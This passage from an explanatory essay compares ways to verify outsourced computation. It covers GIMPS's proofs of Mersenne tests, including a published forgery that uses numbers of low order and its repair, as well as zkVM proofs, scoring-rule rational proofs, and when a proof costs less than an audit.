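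The merged claim is true if both halves are true. If either half is false, the merged claim is false too, unless the volunteer gets a very lucky *j*.

Squaring 3 repeatedly, and keeping only the remainder after division by 127 each time, gives 9, 81, 84, 71, 88, 124, 9, 81. A volunteer who claims that eight squarings give 81 sends the midpoint, 71. If *j* is 2, the merged claim starts at 3² × 71, which leaves 4, and ends at 71² × 81, which leaves 16. The checker squares 4 four times, gets 16, 2, 4 and 16, and accepts. If the volunteer had claimed 80 instead of 81, the merged claim would have ended at 55, and the checker would have rejected it.

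GIMPS avoids the need for worker and checker to exchange messages by taking each random number from a hash of the result and the midpoints so far, as *Proof Verification* (Preda, 2020) describes. The checker stops halving the chain of squarings after a fixed number of rounds and computes the rest itself. With eight rounds and an exponent of 100 million, that leaves about 390,000 squarings, or 0.4 percent of the test.

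Each extra round halves the checker's work but doubles the disk space the volunteer needs. At that exponent, GpuOwl, Preda's program, uses 3 gigabytes for eight rounds and 6 for nine. The 3 gigabytes hold 256 values of 12.5 megabytes each, which the program saves during the test and later uses to build the midpoints. The volunteer then uploads a proof of about 113 megabytes, which contains the result and eight midpoints.

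Pietrzak's full method needs about 2√*T* extra multiplications to prove the result of *T* squarings, or 20,000 for 100 million squarings. But the volunteer would have to save 10,000 values, which would fill 125 gigabytes. GIMPS accepts a slower check so that ordinary PCs can take part.

GIMPS announced the change in September 2020 and expected it to nearly double the project's throughput in the long run. By April 2021 it had made tens of thousands of second tests unnecessary, and the server stopped handing out first-time Lucas–Lehmer tests. Checks are also prompt now. For example, GIMPS's *PrimeNet Exponent Status* records a test from 2 September 2025 that another volunteer certified the next day.

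The older results still need second tests. By April 2026, GIMPS had tested every exponent below 140 million at least once, but as of February it had verified only those below 80 million. Raising the verified limit from 70 million to 80 million took fifteen months. At that pace, the project needs about three more years to verify the remaining Lucas–Lehmer results, which extend to exponents a little above 100 million.

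### A forged proof

*Certifying Giant Nonprimes*, by Hoffmann, Hubáček and colleagues, shows that a malicious volunteer can fake GIMPS's proofs, which GIMPS describes as impossible to fake. Pietrzak designed his method for number systems in which it is hard to find an element of low order, meaning a number that gives 1 when multiplied by itself a few times. In GIMPS's arithmetic, −1 is such a number, since its square is 1.

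In the example with 127, the true result is 81, which shows that 127 is prime because 81 is the square of 9. A saboteur who wants to hide the prime claims −81 instead, which equals 46 modulo 127, and sends −71, or 56, as the midpoint. If *j* is 3, the merged claim starts at 115 and ends at 120. Squaring 115 four times gives 120, so the checker accepts the false result.

This works whenever *j* is odd, because the minus signs then cancel. If *j* is even, the saboteur can try again in the next round, so over eight rounds the forgery fails only 1 time in 256. A server could check for this particular wrong value, but other numbers of low order also work.

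A lazy volunteer can't use the trick, because forging a proof requires the true result and the true midpoints, which take the whole test to compute. GIMPS's proofs therefore prevent rational cheating, and they also catch nearly all accidental errors. A saboteur would have to run about a million tests, on average, before finding a prime to hide, but a successful forgery could delay the prime's discovery by years. Hoffmann and colleagues say that the people at GIMPS and PrimeGrid, a similar project, knew of the weakness and use the proofs mainly to catch accidental errors.

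They repair the proof for Proth numbers, which have the form *k* × 2ⁿ + 1 and are prime only if a similar chain ends at −1. The master only needs to know that the result isn't −1. The checker first tests whether the claimed result differs from −1 by a factor of low order. If the factor isn't of low order, Pietrzak's proof is safe to use. If it is, the checker either confirms the result directly or asks for a proof of an earlier value in the chain and does the last 2,000 or so squarings itself.

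The table compares the methods for a Proth number with an exponent of about 31 million, counting multiplications.

| Method | Volunteer's extra work | Checker's work | Proof size | Safe against saboteurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second full test | 0 | 31.2 million | none | Only if the second tester is honest |
| Pietrzak's proof | 11,167 | 6,000 | about 100 MB | No |
| Hoffmann and colleagues' proof | 13,188 | 10,046 | 102 MB | Yes |
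| Older safe version of Pietrzak's proof | 893,312 | 318,800 | 8,160 MB | Yes |

Safety against saboteurs adds very little work here. But the repair covers only Proth numbers, not the ones GIMPS tests.

### Proofs for any program

GIMPS's proof works because the whole task is one operation repeated. Proofs for arbitrary programs grew out of interactive proofs, which Babai, and separately Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, introduced in the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a powerful computer convinces a much weaker one that a result is correct by answering random questions about it. A hash can again supply the questions, so the worker sends only one message.

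The most popular tool for this today is the zkVM, a simulated processor that can produce a proof of what it ran. As *Unaligned Incentives* (2025) explains, the worker records the run as a table with one row for each clock cycle and one column for each register, a small store that holds a number the processor is using. The worker then proves that each row follows from the previous one under the processor's rules.

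The worker encodes the table so that a single false row changes a large share of the encoded values. It then commits to those values and reveals a few that the hash selects, so the checker doesn't have to read the table itself. This removes the main weakness of ordinary sampling, which would almost certainly miss one false step among billions.

Proving is slow, and it takes longer the more cycles a program runs. *Evaluating Compiler Optimization Impacts on zkVM Performance* (2025) tested two popular zkVMs, RISC Zero and SP1, on a standard set of scientific programs and found that running and proving them was orders of magnitude slower than running them normally. These zkVMs execute one instruction at a time. They also have no built-in arithmetic for decimal numbers, so they imitate it with many whole-number instructions. This especially slows protein simulations and AI models, which consist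 mostly of decimal arithmetic. Special circuits for common operations, such as hashing, make proving faster.

Even if proving a result were only 100 times slower than computing it, a worker in the running example would spend 400 to prove a task that costs 4. No master would pay that to avoid auditing a tenth of the results. A proof can make sense when many parties would otherwise each repeat the computation, as on a blockchain. A thousand computers that each spend 4 on a task spend 4,000, ten times the cost of the proof. A rollup that uses proofs only to settle disputes needs one only when somebody challenges a result.

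### Paying the worker for the truth

*Rational Proofs* (2012), by Pablo Azar and Silvio Micali, proposes paying the worker under a rule that gives the true answer the highest expected reward. The master uses this rule instead of asking for evidence that would convince a sceptic. The idea comes from proper scoring rules, which statisticians developed around 1950 to get honest probability forecasts. A forecaster paid under such a rule can expect to earn the most by reporting the probability they actually believe.

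Suppose a master wants to know how many of 1,000 molecules fit a certain protein. The worker reports a count, and *y* is that count divided by 1,000. The master picks one molecule at random and tests it. With a budget of 10, the master pays 10 × (1 − (1 − *y*)²) if the molecule fits and 10 × (1 − *y*²) if it doesn't. If 300 molecules really fit, the worker's expected pay is as follows.

| Reported count | Pay if the molecule fits | Pay if it doesn't | Expected pay |
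|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 7.00 |
| 300 | 5.10 | 9.10 | 7.90 |
| 500 | 7.50 | 7.50 | 7.50 |

A worker whose reported share is off by *d* loses 10*d*² on average, so it earns the most on average by reporting the true share. The master learns the count after testing a single molecule, even though one test gives almost no evidence about whether 300 is right. Azar and Micali prove that a single message is enough for a very large class of counting problems, including some with an enormous number of cases.

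### When the truth costs too much to find

The rule rewards the truth but doesn't account for the cost of finding it. If testing all 1,000 molecules costs the worker 4, an honest worker keeps 3.90, while one who reports 500 without testing anything keeps 7.50.

A worker can earn even more by doing part of the work. If it tests a random sample of *m* molecules and reports the share that fit, it loses about 2.1/*m* on average and spends 0.004*m* on the tests. The sum of the two is smallest at about 23 molecules, where the worker keeps about 7.72. The reported count would typically be off by about 100 in either direction.

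A larger budget fixes this, but the master would need about 19,000 to make a complete count worthwhile, because skipping the last molecule saves the worker 0.004 and costs it only about 0.21 millionths of the budget. The average payment would then be about 15,000 for work that costs 4. The master could subtract a fixed sum of about 15,000 from every payment, but an honest worker would then owe more than 5,000 three times in ten.

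Later researchers tried to widen the difference in pay between right and wrong answers. *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2018) measures this difference by the least a worker can lose by giving a wrong answer. Under the scoring rule above, a worker whose count is off by one loses a millionth of the budget. The paper's protocols make the loss much larger, in some cases a constant share of the budget, while the master's checking work grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. If every wrong answer lost the worker at least a tenth of the budget, a budget of just over 40 would make it worth paying a cost of 4 to compute the right one.

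Campanelli and Gennaro (2017) ask how to motivate correct work whatever it costs the worker. With one worker, no payment rule with a fixed budget can do this, because a task can always cost more than the budget. The master therefore needs some limit on what the work costs. Kong and colleagues use a second worker and a referee to widen the gap between the pay for correct and incorrect work, since a worker who loses a dispute gets nothing.

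Sampling needs a much smaller budget for the molecules. The worker returns a list of 1,000 yes-or-no answers, and the master tests two at random and pays 10 only if both are right. A worker who answers "no" to everything passes 49 percent of the time and earns 4.90 on average, while an honest worker nets 6. Scoring rules are more useful when the worker counts the cases without examining each one, because then there is no list to sample.

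### When a proof is cheaper than an audit

Suppose an audit redoes the task and costs the same as the worker's own computation, so *v* = *c*. A proof is then cheaper than random audits when its overhead, as a fraction of the task's cost, is smaller than the audit rate it replaces. With *r* = 10 and *c* = 4, that audit rate depends on who the workers are and what the master can collect from them.

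| Situation | Audit rate needed | Largest overhead at which a proof is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Rational workers, fine of 30 | 10% | 10% of the task |
| Rational workers, no fine | 40% | 40% of the task |
| Workers who gain 100 from a wrong answer, fine of 30 | 74% | 74% of the task |

GIMPS's proofs add only about half a percent to the work of the task, so they are more efficient than audits in every row. General-purpose proofs take many times as much work as the task itself, which makes them less efficient than audits throughout. Proofs have the greatest advantage where the master can't collect fines, as with anonymous volunteers. A worker without a valid proof isn't paid, so any reward above the cost of the task and its proof makes honest work the better choice.

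A sound proof also protects against malice and collusion, which the other methods handle only in part. A saboteur willing to lose any deposit still can't produce a valid proof of a false result. Scoring rules give the weakest protection, since a saboteur in the molecule example gives up only 0.40 by reporting 500 instead of 300.

Proofs that are easy to check also help keep the master honest. Checking a GIMPS proof takes so little work that the project can check every result, which leaves no audit rate to announce or secretly lower. If a worker publishes its proof, anyone can confirm that the result is right, so the master can't falsely claim that the worker failed an audit.

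A proof covers only the computation that the master specified. It can't show that the master chose the right program or that a test with a small chance of error gave the right result. GIMPS therefore still repeats the work when a volunteer reports a probable prime. On 11 October 2024 a graphics card in Dublin found a probable prime with 41 million digits. Another card, in San Antonio, confirmed it the next day with a Lucas–Lehmer test, and the project then spent a week checking it with different programs on different hardware.
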